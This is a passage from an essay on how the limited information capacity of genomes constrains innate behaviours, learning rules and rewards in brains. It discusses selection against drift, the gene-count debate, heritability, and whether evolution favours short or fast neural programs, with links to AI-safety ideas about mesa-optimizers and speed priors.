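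Readers of Ngo's dialogue also disagreed about whether pieces of DNA can be maintained independently of one another. The reader who had raised the junk objection accepted that mutation makes DNA harder to maintain, but argued that each piece only has to provide enough benefit to withstand mutation, however many other pieces there are. Another reader replied that all the pieces depend on the same limited amount of selection. If a parent has n children and one survives, selection supplies at most log₂ n bits per generation to repair the whole genome. With two children that is one bit, while eight harmful mutations could destroy up to 16 bits.

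The shared limit on selection is a form of Kimura's limit, and humans could hardly exist if it applied strictly. In the simulations, sites under weak selection behaved almost independently as long as recombination could separate them, which supports the idea that each bit takes a fixed amount of selection to maintain. Once the total selection required reached about 0.1 bits, the sites began to interfere with one another, and the population maintained less information than the same number of independent sites would have. The selection needed per bit is therefore roughly constant when the total is small, but it rises as the total grows, and this limits how much information the population can maintain.

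Better protection against mutation might not raise the cap for long. Cells read genes in three-letter words, and engineers could in principle design an organism with longer words that include spare letters, so that most single mutations had no effect. But selection keeps the cell's copying machinery accurate only because errors do harm. If most errors became harmless, the machinery would deteriorate until errors were again common enough for selection to act on.

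### Readout

Genes affect behavior only through development. One reader of the dialogue thought that a genome could install something like "be more interested in people" but not a method for adding numbers. Others replied that animals have many specific innate behaviors. Someone suggested settling the matter by asking whether a small number of mutations could build in the hand movements for making flint tools, so that evolution could do it in a few million years, but nobody knows the answer.

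Genomes specify behavior indirectly, through development, and this changes how many functional sites a behavior needs. A behavior may need few sites if it can reuse circuits that development already builds, and very many if nothing in the embryo resembles it.

Sexual reproduction can also make it harder to evolve a behavior that needs many gene variants at once. Suppose a behavior needs 20 particular variants and is useless without all of them. If each variant makes up half of the copies of its gene in the population and the variants are inherited independently, only about one sperm or egg in a million will contain the full set, and recombination will break up the set again in the next generation. Hledík and colleagues also note that recombination can be a disadvantage when an adaptation depends on a particular combination. Recombination does no harm once every animal has all 20 variants,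 but the population will reach that point much more easily if each variant is useful by itself.

### The price of one functional site

The cost of keeping one site in order follows from a short calculation. Let μ be the rate at which mutation breaks a copy of the site, h the fitness lost through one broken copy, and q the share of copies that are broken. Mutation adds broken copies at a rate of about μ, and selection removes them at a rate of about qh. When the two balance,

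qh = μ

The left side is also the average fitness lost per copy, so the upkeep equals the mutation rate, about 10⁻⁸ per generation, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ for both copies. It doesn't depend on h, because more harmful mutations are proportionally rarer.

Paying for upkeep isn't enough, though, because drift can still replace the right letter with a wrong one. Let s be the difference in fitness between an animal with the right letter in both copies and one with a wrong letter. If mutation changes any letter into any other equally often, then over a very long time the odds of the right letter against one particular wrong letter are e^(2Ne·s) to 1. There are three wrong letters, so

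probability of the right letter = e^(2Ne·s) / (e^(2Ne·s) + 3)

For an effective population of 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Benefit of the right letter (s) | Share of time it is present | Information held (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% | 0.001 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 48% | 0.17 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 98% | 1.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.99% | 2.0 |

The change happens at a selective advantage of around 1/(2Ne), or 5 × 10⁻⁵, which amounts to about one extra surviving child in every 20,000. A site with a much smaller advantage is close to random, and a site with an advantage several times larger nearly always has the right letter. This threshold is roughly the minimum advantage a site needs to hold genetic information, and it is 2,500 times the fitness lost in maintaining that information.

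The fitness advantage a trait needs for selection to maintain it against drift depends on the size of the population, not on the length of the genome. For an invertebrate with an effective population of a million, it is a hundred times smaller than for humans. Such an animal could keep small refinements to its innate behavior that drift would erase in a large mammal.

Now compare this with a textbook simplicity prior, which halves the weight of a solution for every extra bit. Suppose that two genetic designs produce exactly the same behavior. One needs 10 functional sites and the other needs 1,010, and in both designs every site is essential. The longer design has 2,000 more bits, so the prior favors the shorter one by a factor of 2²⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 600 digits. Selection against the longer design comes only from its extra upkeep:

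1,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 2 × 10⁻⁵

That is less than half the entry price, so drift would largely hide it. Putting it into the formula for the odds gives the shorter design an advantage of e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1. Selection would need roughly 3,500 extra bits to produce the factor of two that the textbook prior charges for one. (Mutation would also come across the shorter design far more easily, but that is a bias in which variants arise, and it would exist even if genomes had no limit on their size.)

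Selection is much less effective at preserving details that contribute little. Consider 1,000 sites that each add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to fitness. Together they could add half a percent, a hundred times the threshold for maintaining a single site, yet each would have the right letter only 27% of the time. A single site worth half a percent would almost always have the right letter. The threshold applies to each site separately, so evolution keeps information that contributes a lot per site and loses most of the rest.

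Selection therefore limits how much useful information a genome can hold, and each piece must improve fitness by some minimum amount to be kept. Below the limit on total information, selection barely penalizes length itself.

The minimum benefit a site needs for selection to maintain it still explains why a large brain needs wiring rules. A site in such a rule affects thousands or millions of synapses at once, so it can easily add one extra child in 20,000, while a site that helped to specify only one of 10¹⁴ synapses almost never could. If a human genome had room to list every synapse, the list would take up nearly two million billion sites, and each copy would pick up about 30 million new errors every generation. Selection couldn't correct them, because hardly any would affect how many children a person had.

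## What a small genome encodes: behaviors, learning rules or rewards

Indigo buntings migrate at night and steer by the stars. They apparently inherit only a rule that the still point of the sky marks north, and learn the map of the stars by watching the sky. The biologist Stephen Emlen raised young buntings in a planetarium whose sky turned around the star Betelgeuse, and in autumn they set their course as if Betelgeuse were the North Star. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), finds it hard to imagine an animal inheriting anything as detailed as a star atlas, since a typical bird probably has fewer than 50,000 genes.

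A genome can use its limited capacity to encode finished behaviors, learning rules like this one, or rewards, the internal signals that make an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Researchers disagree about the mix, and they argued early on about the number of human genes.

### The gene shortage

When biologists published the first drafts of the human genome in 2001, they estimated that it had about 34,000 genes, well below earlier predictions of 50,000 to 100,000. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had already argued that humans have a "gene shortage". In *Genes and Cultures*, Ehrlich and Feldman (2003) call this shortage perhaps the most important reason to doubt that genetic differences explain much of the variation in human behavior. People have only about three times as many genes as fruit flies, and many of the extra ones look like duplicates. Ehrlich and Feldman doubt that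 a few additional genes could explain why people compose sonatas and build hydrogen bombs when flies mostly eat and mate. They attribute the difference mostly to culture and to a brain that is very good at learning.

Steven Pinker (2002) replies to the gene-count argument in "The Slate's Last Stand", a chapter of *The Blank Slate*. Nobody knows how many genes it takes to build a specialized mental skill or a general learner, so the count favors neither. The worm *C. elegans* has about 18,000 genes, roughly half the human estimate of the time. If fewer genes meant more freedom from biology, the worm would be freer than a person, but its 302 neurons have a fixed wiring diagram and it does little besides eat, mate and follow or avoid smells. The human estimate has since fallen to about 20,000, close to the worm's number, which makes the comparison even less informative.

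The counting argument assumes that a given set of traits requires a corresponding number of genes, an assumption that *Why the (gene) counting argument fails in the massive modularity debate* (Plaisance, Reydon and Elgin, 2012) criticizes. *Language, Biology, and the Mind* (Marcus, 2004) explains why genes don't work this way. Each gene has a stretch that encodes a protein and another that controls when the cell makes it, so it resembles an if-then statement in a computer program. For example, one set of genes contains the instructions for both forms of the African butterfly *Bicyclus*, which grows up green and shiny in the rainy season and dull brown in the fall. A researcher can choose the form by changing the temperature in the lab.

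Genes can also switch on other genes. The gene *Pax-6* starts a cascade of about 2,500 genes that build an eye. When the biologist Walter Gehring activated it in a fly's antenna, an extra eye grew there. A very small genetic change can therefore have an elaborate effect if it reuses instructions already in the genome.

One of Pinker's supporting arguments is weaker. He cites the geneticist Jean-Michel Claverie's suggestion that complexity might depend on the number of possible combinations of active and inactive genes. By that measure, a human with 16,000 more genes than a worm would be 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ times as complex. But most of those combinations never occur in any cell, and more possible states don't let a genome specify more designs. With today's gene counts, the same measure would make people about as complex as worms.

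The genome's capacity is better measured in bits than in genes. The conserved part of the human genome can hold 490 million bits, or 24,500 for each of 20,000 genes, and most of those bits lie outside protein-coding sequences. That leaves room for a great many innate circuits.

Ehrlich and Feldman have a better argument, which doesn't depend on counting. They concede that a few genes could in theory program millions of behaviors, but argue that it would then be hard to change one behavior without changing others. They compare the genes to a mountain stream that forms a complicated delta when it enters a floodplain. Altering the stream would shift many channels at once, whereas a change in the environment is like rocks thrown into one channel, which redirect only that one.

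This limits what evolution can adjust, but not absolutely. The "if" part of a gene can change so that the gene becomes active in one more place without changing its activity elsewhere. Closely related deer mice dig very different burrows, so evolution can change a specific behavior without redesigning the whole animal.

### Circuits that prepare an animal to learn

Nobody in the current debate thinks the mind starts out blank. Learning itself requires some innate circuitry, as Pinker points out in *A Biological Understanding of Human Nature* (2002). The information an animal receives also doesn't determine what the animal does with it. On hearing human speech, one species flees, another imitates the sound, and a child analyzes the grammar.

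Zador thinks much of the genome's information about the brain specifies circuits that work from birth and speed up later learning. Some of these circuits produce specific responses. The smell of blood attracts sharks, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine without learning that foxes are dangerous. Other circuits provide a framework that experience fills in. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn whose faces they are. The brain's language areas may also be ready for language in general, which would help a child learn the vocabulary and grammar of whichever language it hears.

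Artificial networks that process images show how wiring can contain knowledge without containing any finished behavior. Connecting every pixel of a 28-by-28 image to every neuron in a layer of the same size requires 614,656 adjustable connection strengths. A convolutional network instead connects each neuron to a small patch of pixels and uses the same strengths for every patch, so a layer with three-by-three patches needs only nine. This arrangement builds in the fact that a shape looks much the same wherever it appears, but it contains no knowledge of particular objects such as cats or chairs. Zador expects evolution to have found constraints of this kind, and perhaps many that engineers haven't discovered.

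Zador therefore holds that animals inherit both behaviors and ways of learning, but he does not estimate how much of the genome's capacity goes to each.

### A learning cortex with innate steering

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates the learned from the innate more sharply, by brain region. In his account, the cortex learns from scratch. Its local connections start out more or less random and contain no useful knowledge until experience changes them. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which are much smaller and lie deep in the brain, contain innate circuits that steer this learning. These circuits respond to things like pain, hunger and sweetness, and send the cortex signals that indicate which of its actions turned out well.

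A system that learns from scratch can still have a lot of innate structure. Byrnes thinks that the genome largely determines which areas of the cortex connect to which and how their tissue differs, so that each area tends to learn particular kinds of patterns. Similarly, a convolutional network's layout is set before training, even though its connection strengths start out random. The steering circuits also needn't be finished at birth. For example, sex drive rises at puberty because the body matures, not through learning.

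Byrnes points out that someone who likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbor and 5,000 other things doesn't have a separate gene for each. Genes that affect taste help explain why they like the chocolate, and genes that affect the sense of beauty help explain why they like the river, but a first kiss on the riverbank would also make them like the river more. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of rough computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

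At 200 bits per line, the guess of 5,000 lines for the reward circuits comes to a million bits, or 0.2% of the 490 million that the conserved part of the genome can hold. A list of desires would take about 40% of that capacity if it had a million lines, and 400 times the capacity if it had a billion. So the genome has ample room for the reward circuits and none for the longest list. The shortest list might just fit, so size alone doesn't rule it out, though it would leave much less room for the rest of the body.

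### Concepts without a fixed address

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who also work on AI safety, offer such a reason. They begin with a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a system to value trees. The system will probably learn a concept of a tree, but nobody can say before training which of its internal connections will hold that concept. So engineers can't write code in advance that reads the concept and rewards the system for thinking about trees.

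The same problem arises with a concept such as death. A child learns about death from experience and conversation, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from person to person. Development can't connect a fear circuit to those neurons because nothing distinguishes them from other neurons before the child learns the concept. Turner and Pope conclude that the genome can't directly specify a fear of death, or a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about cheating on a partner or has met a person of higher status.

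The nerve cells for raw sensations are in predictable places, so development could connect a simple detector for cute faces to cells in the retina, and a reward circuit to the detector. On this account, human values grow out of fairly simple rewards like this. A child finds that certain people bring warmth and food, learns to think of them as family, and comes to care about them in ways that no gene specifies.

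Turner disputes the idea that concepts end up in similar enough places in everyone for a gene to specify an approximate location. The counterexample is people blind from birth. Their brains use the visual areas for other tasks, so their concept of a person probably sits in a different place, but they care about other people as much as anyone does.

### Picking out a concept by example

Some critics answer that a circuit can find a concept even if the genome doesn't specify where it is. Suppose the genome encoded a handful of pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, the circuit could find the neurons that respond most strongly to all of them and connect those neurons to a reward. The pictures would only have to distinguish the tree concept from the other concepts the brain has learned, not define a tree exactly. If each picture eliminates half of the remaining candidates, 20 pictures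 are enough to pick out one concept from a million.

The same method might work for death. It follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves an animal unable to do anything. A learned concept that fits all three clues is probably the concept of death, whether or not a person's culture believes in ghosts. Turner grants that this is possible in theory but thinks it very unlikely in practice, partly because illness and unconsciousness are also concepts that would need detectors. Pope adds that children often have to learn that death is bad, and that fear of death could follow from almost any other goal, since the dead can't pursue goals.

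The cost depends on what the examples are. Ten black-and-white pictures of 32 by 32 pixels contain 10,240 bits, which would need at least 5,120 sites in the genome. One wrong pixel would hardly matter, so the benefit of the pictures would be spread thinly across all those sites. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, selection can't reliably maintain a site that adds much less than 5 × 10⁻⁵ to fitness. Together, the pictures would have to be worth

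5,120 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter of an animal's fitness. Few preferences can be worth that much. A crude template of 100 bits, such as two dark patches above a third, needs only 50 sites and a benefit of a quarter of one percent. Evolution could therefore afford rough cues for many things but detailed pictures of almost none.

Rough innate cues can be enough if learning takes over. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving object it sees, which is usually its mother, and then learns what she looks like in detail. The innate detector only has to work for a short time. A similar mechanism in humans might store the face a baby sees most often, or the faces of people with a familiar smell, and treat those people as family. Such mechanisms fail to identify kin when the cue is misleading. Goslings can become attached to people, and adopted children love parents who are not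 genetically related to them.

The body provides another kind of cue. Animals regulated their energy and water long before they had large brains, so a signal for hunger already existed when the cortex evolved. Development could connect that old signal to the new learning system, and the animal would then learn which objects are food. This works well for hunger and thirst, but it is harder to see which bodily signal would correspond to loyalty or fairness.

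Turner's argument still holds in a narrower form. Genes are unlikely to specify a direct connection to an abstract concept, but they could still influence the concept through cues that are usually present when an animal learns it.

### What heritability can show

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that the argument misunderstands evolution. Genetic variants produced slightly different spines, and the variants that worked better spread, so no genome had to locate a finished spine. Miller thinks values evolved in the same way. But his comparison leaves out the difficulty Turner raised. Selection can only act on variants that development can produce. A mutation can affect the cells of a spine in the same way in every animal because they develop in predictable places, whereas a learned concept has no predictable place.

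Miller's main evidence is heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%. Political values are about 40% heritable, and religious and moral attitudes are heritable too. For many such traits, growing up in the same household makes little difference. Miller concludes that genes shape even abstract values, contrary to what a theory with only a few simple innate rewards would suggest.

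Ehrlich and Feldman reject most inferences from heritability. They argue that twin studies overestimate heritability by assuming that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins'. Later studies of DNA itself also found genetic influences on behavior, spread over many variants with tiny effects, so it would be hard to dismiss all of the evidence on these grounds.

Their point that genes can affect traits indirectly is more useful here. Suppose that people treat tall children better and that this makes the children more outgoing. Twin studies would then find that being outgoing is heritable, even though the genes responsible affect height. Genes could affect political values just as indirectly. Byrnes suggests that someone might be born with rewards that make authoritarian ideas appealing, hear no such ideas during a sheltered childhood, and adopt them after encountering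 them as an adult. This would also explain why the heritability of many traits rises with age. Miller thinks that rise counts against the idea that genes have most of their effect before birth.

Heritability also can't measure how much of a trait is innate. People usually have two eyes because of their genes, but the heritability of the number of eyes is close to zero because most people with one eye lost the other through injury or disease. And an opinion about something people know only from the news can be 40% heritable. Pope accepts that genes may explain about half of the variation in values. Pope and Turner dispute how genes produce that variation, which twin studies can't settle.

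### Evidence from mice, monkeys and cell types

The deer mice Zador describes dig like their biological parents even when another species raises them, so they must inherit more than a general ability to learn. But we can't tell from the fostering experiment what else they inherit. The two species might have different digging circuits, which would fit Zador's emphasis on innate circuits. Or they might find different amounts of digging rewarding and stop at different points, which would fit Byrnes's emphasis on rewards.

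The evidence on faces is mixed. According to Marcus, newborn babies can tell a face from a scrambled one. Zador cites monkeys that grew up without seeing faces and still preferred them at first sight. In 2017, however, researchers at Harvard Medical School reported that monkeys raised without faces didn't look at them preferentially and failed to develop the areas of cortex that normally respond to faces. If they are right about the cortex, the genome doesn't specify a finished face area there. It might specify a crude detector elsewhere that directs a baby's eyes to faces, so that the cortex can learn about them. Such a detector would be compatible with all three accounts.

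Fear of snakes also seems to be learned with some innate help, rather than fully innate. Ehrlich and Feldman cite Jared Diamond, who saw no sign of an innate fear of snakes or spiders in New Guinea, although a third or more of the snake species there are poisonous. Children regularly caught large spiders, singed off the hairs and ate them. This counts against an innate fear that appears in everyone, but people could still have an innate tendency to notice snakes. That would make it easier to learn to fear snakes where adults fear them, and to learn which ones are harmless where adults know them well.

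Atlases that sort brain cells by the genes they use hint at where innate structure sits. In mice and humans, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain more distinct types of neuron than the cortex, although the human cortex is far larger. Byrnes's account would predict this, because an innate circuit needs distinct cell types so that each cell connects to the right partners during development, while a learning circuit can repeat a few types many times and acquire the details through experience. But the number of types is only a rough guide to innate structure. The same regions control hormones, breathing and body temperature, which would require many cell types anyway, and a type that differs from its neighbors in two genes adds less information than one that differs in 50.

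The evidence so far suggests that genomes encode a mixture of behaviors, learning rules and rewards. Short-lived animals rely heavily on innate behaviors, and mammals have some too. For the human cortex, an inherited layout, learning rules and innate signals that steer learning seem to be the simpler explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the genome's information goes to each.

### When a goal is shorter than a list

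An animal that learns what to do from rewards may also learn to plan. Planning is a form of search, so an animal that learned to plan would be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short descriptions to favor mesa-optimizers, because a search procedure and a goal can be described more briefly than a list of behaviors with an entry for every situation.

Suppose that a list covers n situations and takes b bits for each, while the search procedure takes S bits and the goal takes O bits. Searching has the shorter description when

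S + O < n × b

If the search procedure takes 20,000 bits, the goal 100 bits and each list entry 20 bits, searching needs fewer bits than the list once there are more than 1,005 situations. With a goal of 10,240 bits, the size of the ten pictures, that number rises to 1,512. So searching can still save bits when the goal is moderately large, but it takes more situations to do so.

Zador's example of a very short rule is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. Go suits this argument well because its rules fit on a page and define both the legal moves and what counts as winning, yet it has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to list.

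An animal's situation differs from Go in two ways. First, one simple rule can replace many entries in the list. "Move away from anything that grows rapidly in your field of view" protects a mouse from hawks, owls and falling branches without any search. The comparison should therefore be with the shortest set of such rules, which may be much shorter than n × b.

Second, an animal doesn't start out knowing the rules of its world. To search, it needs a model of its surroundings that predicts what its actions will lead to. A genome has no room for a detailed model, but the animal can learn one, which takes very little genetic information. The goal then has to refer to things in the learned model, which raises Turner's problem again. "Have many grandchildren" is a short goal in English because English speakers already know what grandchildren are. An egg decodes the genome without any such knowledge,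 and development would have to identify the concept of a grandchild in a brain that hasn't learned it yet. When the model is learned, the goal can therefore take a lot of genetic information to specify.

Goals that refer to bodily signals avoid the problem. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a child who stubs a toe knows from the pain alone that something has gone wrong, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out how a sore toe affects its chances of having descendants. Pinker gives the similar example of a taste for sugar and fat. When both were scarce, this taste was a good substitute for a goal like "stay well nourished", and it takes only a few receptors and connections to specify. It now leads people to eat more than is good for them. So if compression favors animals that search, it should favor those that search for simple stand-ins for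 fitness rather than for fitness itself.

A goal can also be so irregular that it has to be encoded as a list of how good the outcome is in each situation. If each of the n entries takes g bits, the list takes n × g bits. For large n, encoding the goal and searching for the behavior is shorter than encoding the behavior only if g is smaller than b, the number of bits needed to specify what to do in each situation. Otherwise, the genome might as well encode the behavior.

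The genome may not have to encode a search procedure. If a general learning system can discover planning during an animal's life, then a short genome favors encoding the learning system rather than the planner. Hubinger and colleagues' argument would then apply mainly to whatever biases learning has, and only indirectly to evolution.

Selection makes a design half as likely for roughly every 3,500 extra bits it requires, so saving 10,000 bits would favor a search procedure by only about seven to one. The minimum benefit each site must provide to survive drift matters more. Suppose that one animal in a thousand ever meets a certain danger, and that an innate response to it increases that animal's expected number of offspring by 1%. The response's average benefit across the population is then 10⁻⁵. In a mammal with an effective population of 10,000, drift would erase the response, but a general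 ability to plan would easily persist because it helps in every unfamiliar danger. An insect species, with its much larger population, could keep the response.

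## Whether the genomic bottleneck also penalizes running time

An animal that plans has to search at every decision, whereas an innate response is available immediately. A limit on genome size doesn't penalize this extra computation, because the code for a planner is the same length whether each decision takes ten steps or ten million.

The experiments on compressed networks don't penalize running time either. Shuvaev and colleagues minimize only error plus genome size. Their digit-recognition network performs 635,200 multiplications per digit, one for each connection, whether its genome has 613 or 1,973 parameters. A directly trained network of the same shape performs the same number.

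Growing the network takes work too. The larger genome needs 910 multiplications to generate each connection, so the whole network takes

635,200 × 910 ≈ 578 million

multiplications to grow, as many as it later needs to recognize 910 digits. The smaller genome needs only 255 per connection. In this case a shorter genome made growth quicker, but the grown network ran no faster.

In Hamidi and colleagues' memory experiments, networks that remember more digits run slower, though their genomes stay almost the same size. With modules of 80 neurons, a network that remembers two digits has one module and makes about 6,400 multiplications per time step. One that remembers up to 40 digits has 39 modules and 38 sets of connections between them, so it makes about 77 times as many.

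A short code can still make a faster circuit possible. The generated connections between two modules were so regular that 7 of a possible 80 patterns reproduced them with 90% fidelity. A circuit could therefore pass the signals through 7 intermediate neurons, using 1,120 multiplications instead of 6,400, though the result would be approximate and take one more step in sequence. Nothing in the experiment rewarded this shortcut, so the network kept all 6,400 connections. Something other than genome size has to favor the faster circuit.

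### Short codes and long computations

Real brains also come from long computations that start with a short code. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger contends that the information in a neural network has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy, with no shortcuts. *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (TechTalks, 2021) quotes his account of this process, in which active stretches of the genome make products that change which stretches become active next. Some steps are possible only at one moment in this sequence.

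The physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) gives the example of the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1. That phrase describes the number completely, but finding the number takes a lot of computation.

Depth differs from description length. A string of a million zeros is simple and shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses have a long description but are shallow too, since the quickest way to produce them is to copy them out. Bennett suggests in *Complexity in the Universe* that the second million digits of pi may be deep. A short program can produce them, but the obvious one has to calculate the first million digits and throw them away.

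The running time of the shortest program is an unreliable measure, because a program one bit longer might be vastly faster. So the exact definition uses two numbers, d and s. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. With s = 100, the idea that the object arose in fewer than d steps is about as plausible as a fair coin landing tails 100 times in a row.

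Depth is also unlikely to increase quickly. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, illustrates this with a flask of sterile broth. Bacteria won't suddenly form in it, but a single bacterium can soon fill it with descendants. The first bacterium contains evidence of billions of years of evolution, which the copies add little to. By the same reasoning, repeating a brain module a million times makes the brain much larger but adds little to its depth.

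The relevant measure for the bottleneck is a brain's depth relative to its genome. A brain is deep in this sense if every nearly shortest program that computes it from the genome and the egg runs slowly. If Hiesinger is right that growth has no shortcuts, brains are deep relative to their genomes. But a program that skipped the chemistry and applied the wiring rules directly might run much faster than an embryo develops, and nobody has shown that such a program is impossible.

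A long childhood isn't evidence of depth either. Human neurons take about ten times as long to mature as mouse neurons, according to *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, although the two genomes are similar in length. *Old enough to be a model?*, a review of neurons grown from stem cells, reports that human neurons mature slowly even when transplanted into a mouse brain, so the delay comes from the cells themselves. The review attributes the slow pace of human development partly to longer-lasting proteins and slower metabolism. Human cells may therefore take longer over each step rather than perform more steps. Bennett similarly notes that an old rock can be shallow because little has happened to it.

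### A lifetime under Levin's measure

Levin's measure counts running time only through its logarithm. For a human life, assume that 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on four signals a second for 80 years, or 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁴ × 4 × 2.5 × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ synaptic events

log₂ 10²⁴ ≈ 80 bits

Eighty bits is about a six-millionth of the 490 million bits that the conserved part of the human genome can hold. The estimate of brain activity hardly affects this comparison. If a computer needed a thousand steps to simulate each synaptic event, the total would rise to 90 bits.

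Under the speed prior, program length can matter far more than running time. In the version that Filan and colleagues proposed, all objects that need more than 10²⁴ steps share at most 10⁻²⁴ of the weight, or about 2⁻⁸⁰. The length of a 490-million-bit program alone reduces its weight by a factor of 2 to the power of 490 million.

In natural selection, differences between rival brains matter more than totals. Suppose one brain does the same job as another with a thousandth of the activity. Levin's measure counts that reduction as 10 bits, which is what five functional sites can hold. If the efficient brain needed six extra sites, it would therefore score worse than the wasteful one. Natural selection would almost certainly favor the efficient brain, because neural activity uses a lot of energy. Levin's measure thus gives running time a definite penalty, but that penalty is a poor model of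 the burden running time places on an animal.

### Steeper charges for time

The answer changes completely if every step adds the same amount to the total:

cost = ℓ + λt

Here ℓ is the length of the code in bits, t is the number of steps, and λ is the number of bits that each step counts as. Over a human lifetime, time counts for more than the genome's 490 million bits if one bit is equivalent to fewer than 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic events, the number that occur in a brain in five seconds.

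A linear penalty on running time can also favor a circuit with a long code that saves only a little time per use, if the animal uses it often enough. In the multiplication example, the big table saves 30 steps per answer but takes nearly 20 million more bits than the procedure. For a single multiplication, the table has the lower total penalty only if each step counts as more than 666,600 bits. For a million multiplications, two thirds of a bit per step is enough.

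Computer scientists also measure a circuit's work by its size, the number of its basic operations, or gates. Repetition in the wiring makes a small genome workable, but it doesn't reduce circuit size. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" is the same length for a thousand neurons as for a billion, but the larger grid has a million times as many gates. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) points out that gate count is a kind of description length, because describing a circuit gate by gate takes more bits the more gates it has. A penalty on circuit size is therefore close to a penalty on the length of the wiring list, which the genome never has to store.

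Circuit depth (unrelated to logical depth) is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The brain is fast by this measure. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* notes that people can name a picture or recognize a spoken noun in about half a second. Neurons need a few milliseconds per step, so the brain must reach the answer in only about a hundred sequential steps, although huge numbers of neurons may work in parallel.

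The four kinds of penalty give very different totals for a human brain. The circuit figures assume that all 10¹⁴ synapses could contribute at each of the hundred steps.

| Charge for time | What it counts | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the steps (Levin) | 10²⁴ events in a lifetime | 80 |
| One bit per step | 10²⁴ events in a lifetime | 10²⁴ |
| One bit per gate | up to 10¹⁶ gates for a half-second answer | up to 10¹⁶ |
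| One bit per layer of depth | about 100 layers for a half-second answer | about 100 |

A strong penalty on depth favors enormous lookup tables, a point raised in the discussion of Hubinger's essay. A table with n entries needs a depth of only about log₂ n, so a table with a million entries takes 20 layers and one with a trillion takes 40. One reader proposed counting the length of the wires as well. The volume a signal can reach grows with the cube of the travel time, so looking up one of n entries takes time proportional to at least the cube root of n. By this measure, going from a million entries to a trillion makes a lookup 100 times slower, while the depth only doubles. This is probably the better measure for brains, because their signals travel along physical wires.

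Heavily penalizing running time can also make a system generalize badly. Hubinger imagines a program that learns to predict balls bouncing inside a box. If each ball collides only with its neighbors during training, the fastest program checks only for those collisions and fails once the balls mix. The shortest program has one rule for any two balls, so it keeps working. Hubinger adds that more varied training would reduce the problem. Still, the benefit Baum expected from compact programs doesn't automatically extend to fast ones, and strong pressure for speed could undo some of it.

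### The case that brains favor speed

Hubinger nevertheless argues that a speed prior is much closer to what our brains do than a simplicity prior is. Compared with a computer, a brain has a huge amount of memory close to where it is needed, but it takes each step very slowly. It can easily store another fact, but another thousand steps in sequence would take several seconds. A brain should therefore tend to learn algorithms that use a lot of memory and few steps. People can do very complex tasks, so a bias toward speed can't rule them out.

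Both the hundred-step limit and energy constraints support this argument. Hubinger expects energy efficiency to correlate with speed, so a speed prior should be a good guide to anything that evolution has made efficient. Faster designs don't always use less energy, because splitting a task into parallel parts usually takes slightly more computation in total. But *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay and discussion about the physical limits of brains, points out that moving data along wires also takes energy. Parallel designs like the brain's, which keep memory next to the computation, avoid much of that energy use but need more memory.

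This is a good argument about how brains learn. It says much less about which brains evolution favors, because memory is plentiful in a brain and scarce in a genome. Take the multiplication table for single digits, which needs 700 bits. A child can store it in a few hundred of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. To pass it on genetically would take 350 functional sites, and for all of them to withstand drift in a population of 10,000, the table would have to raise fitness by

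350 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.75%

Very few facts are worth that much to an animal. The same table is thus easy to learn and hard to inherit.

A genome that holds few facts can build a brain that memorizes many. A child learning to add may start by counting on fingers, which needs little memory but many steps, and later remember the answers. Learning in this way replaces a slow method that takes little information to specify with a faster one that takes more, and the genome doesn't have to hold the extra information.

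Hubinger moves between these two levels, starting with the algorithms a brain can learn and then suggesting that people who like how humans turned out should like "the prior used to select us". But evolution selected us, and evolution works on genomes. Hubinger also raises the separate concern that human values may depend on particular innate features of the brain, in which case a speed prior without those features might produce nothing we would want.

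### Energy and reaction time

Someone who shares Hubinger's view could answer that evolution built this kind of brain because slow or wasteful ones did worse, which is very likely true. Laughlin (2014) argues in *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?* that neurons have to use energy efficiently and that this shapes how the whole brain is organized.

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. Suppose fitness falls in proportion to the energy wasted. A circuit that raises the brain's consumption by 1% then lowers fitness by 0.2%, which is 40 times the threshold at which selection overcomes drift. Maintaining 1,000 extra functional sites lowers fitness by only 0.002%, so on these assumptions selection against the circuit is 100 times stronger than selection against the extra sites.

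Animals would face this pressure even if their genomes had unlimited room. The same goes for reaction time, and for the time an animal takes to learn. Shuvaev and colleagues model the last of these with a survival rule:

p(t + 1) = p(t) [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is the share of its decisions that are correct, and α is how dangerous mistakes are. The rule has no term for genome size. If α is 0.5, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 97% chance of surviving the next step, and one that is right 10% of the time has a 55% chance. A slow learner spends more steps at the lower survival rate.

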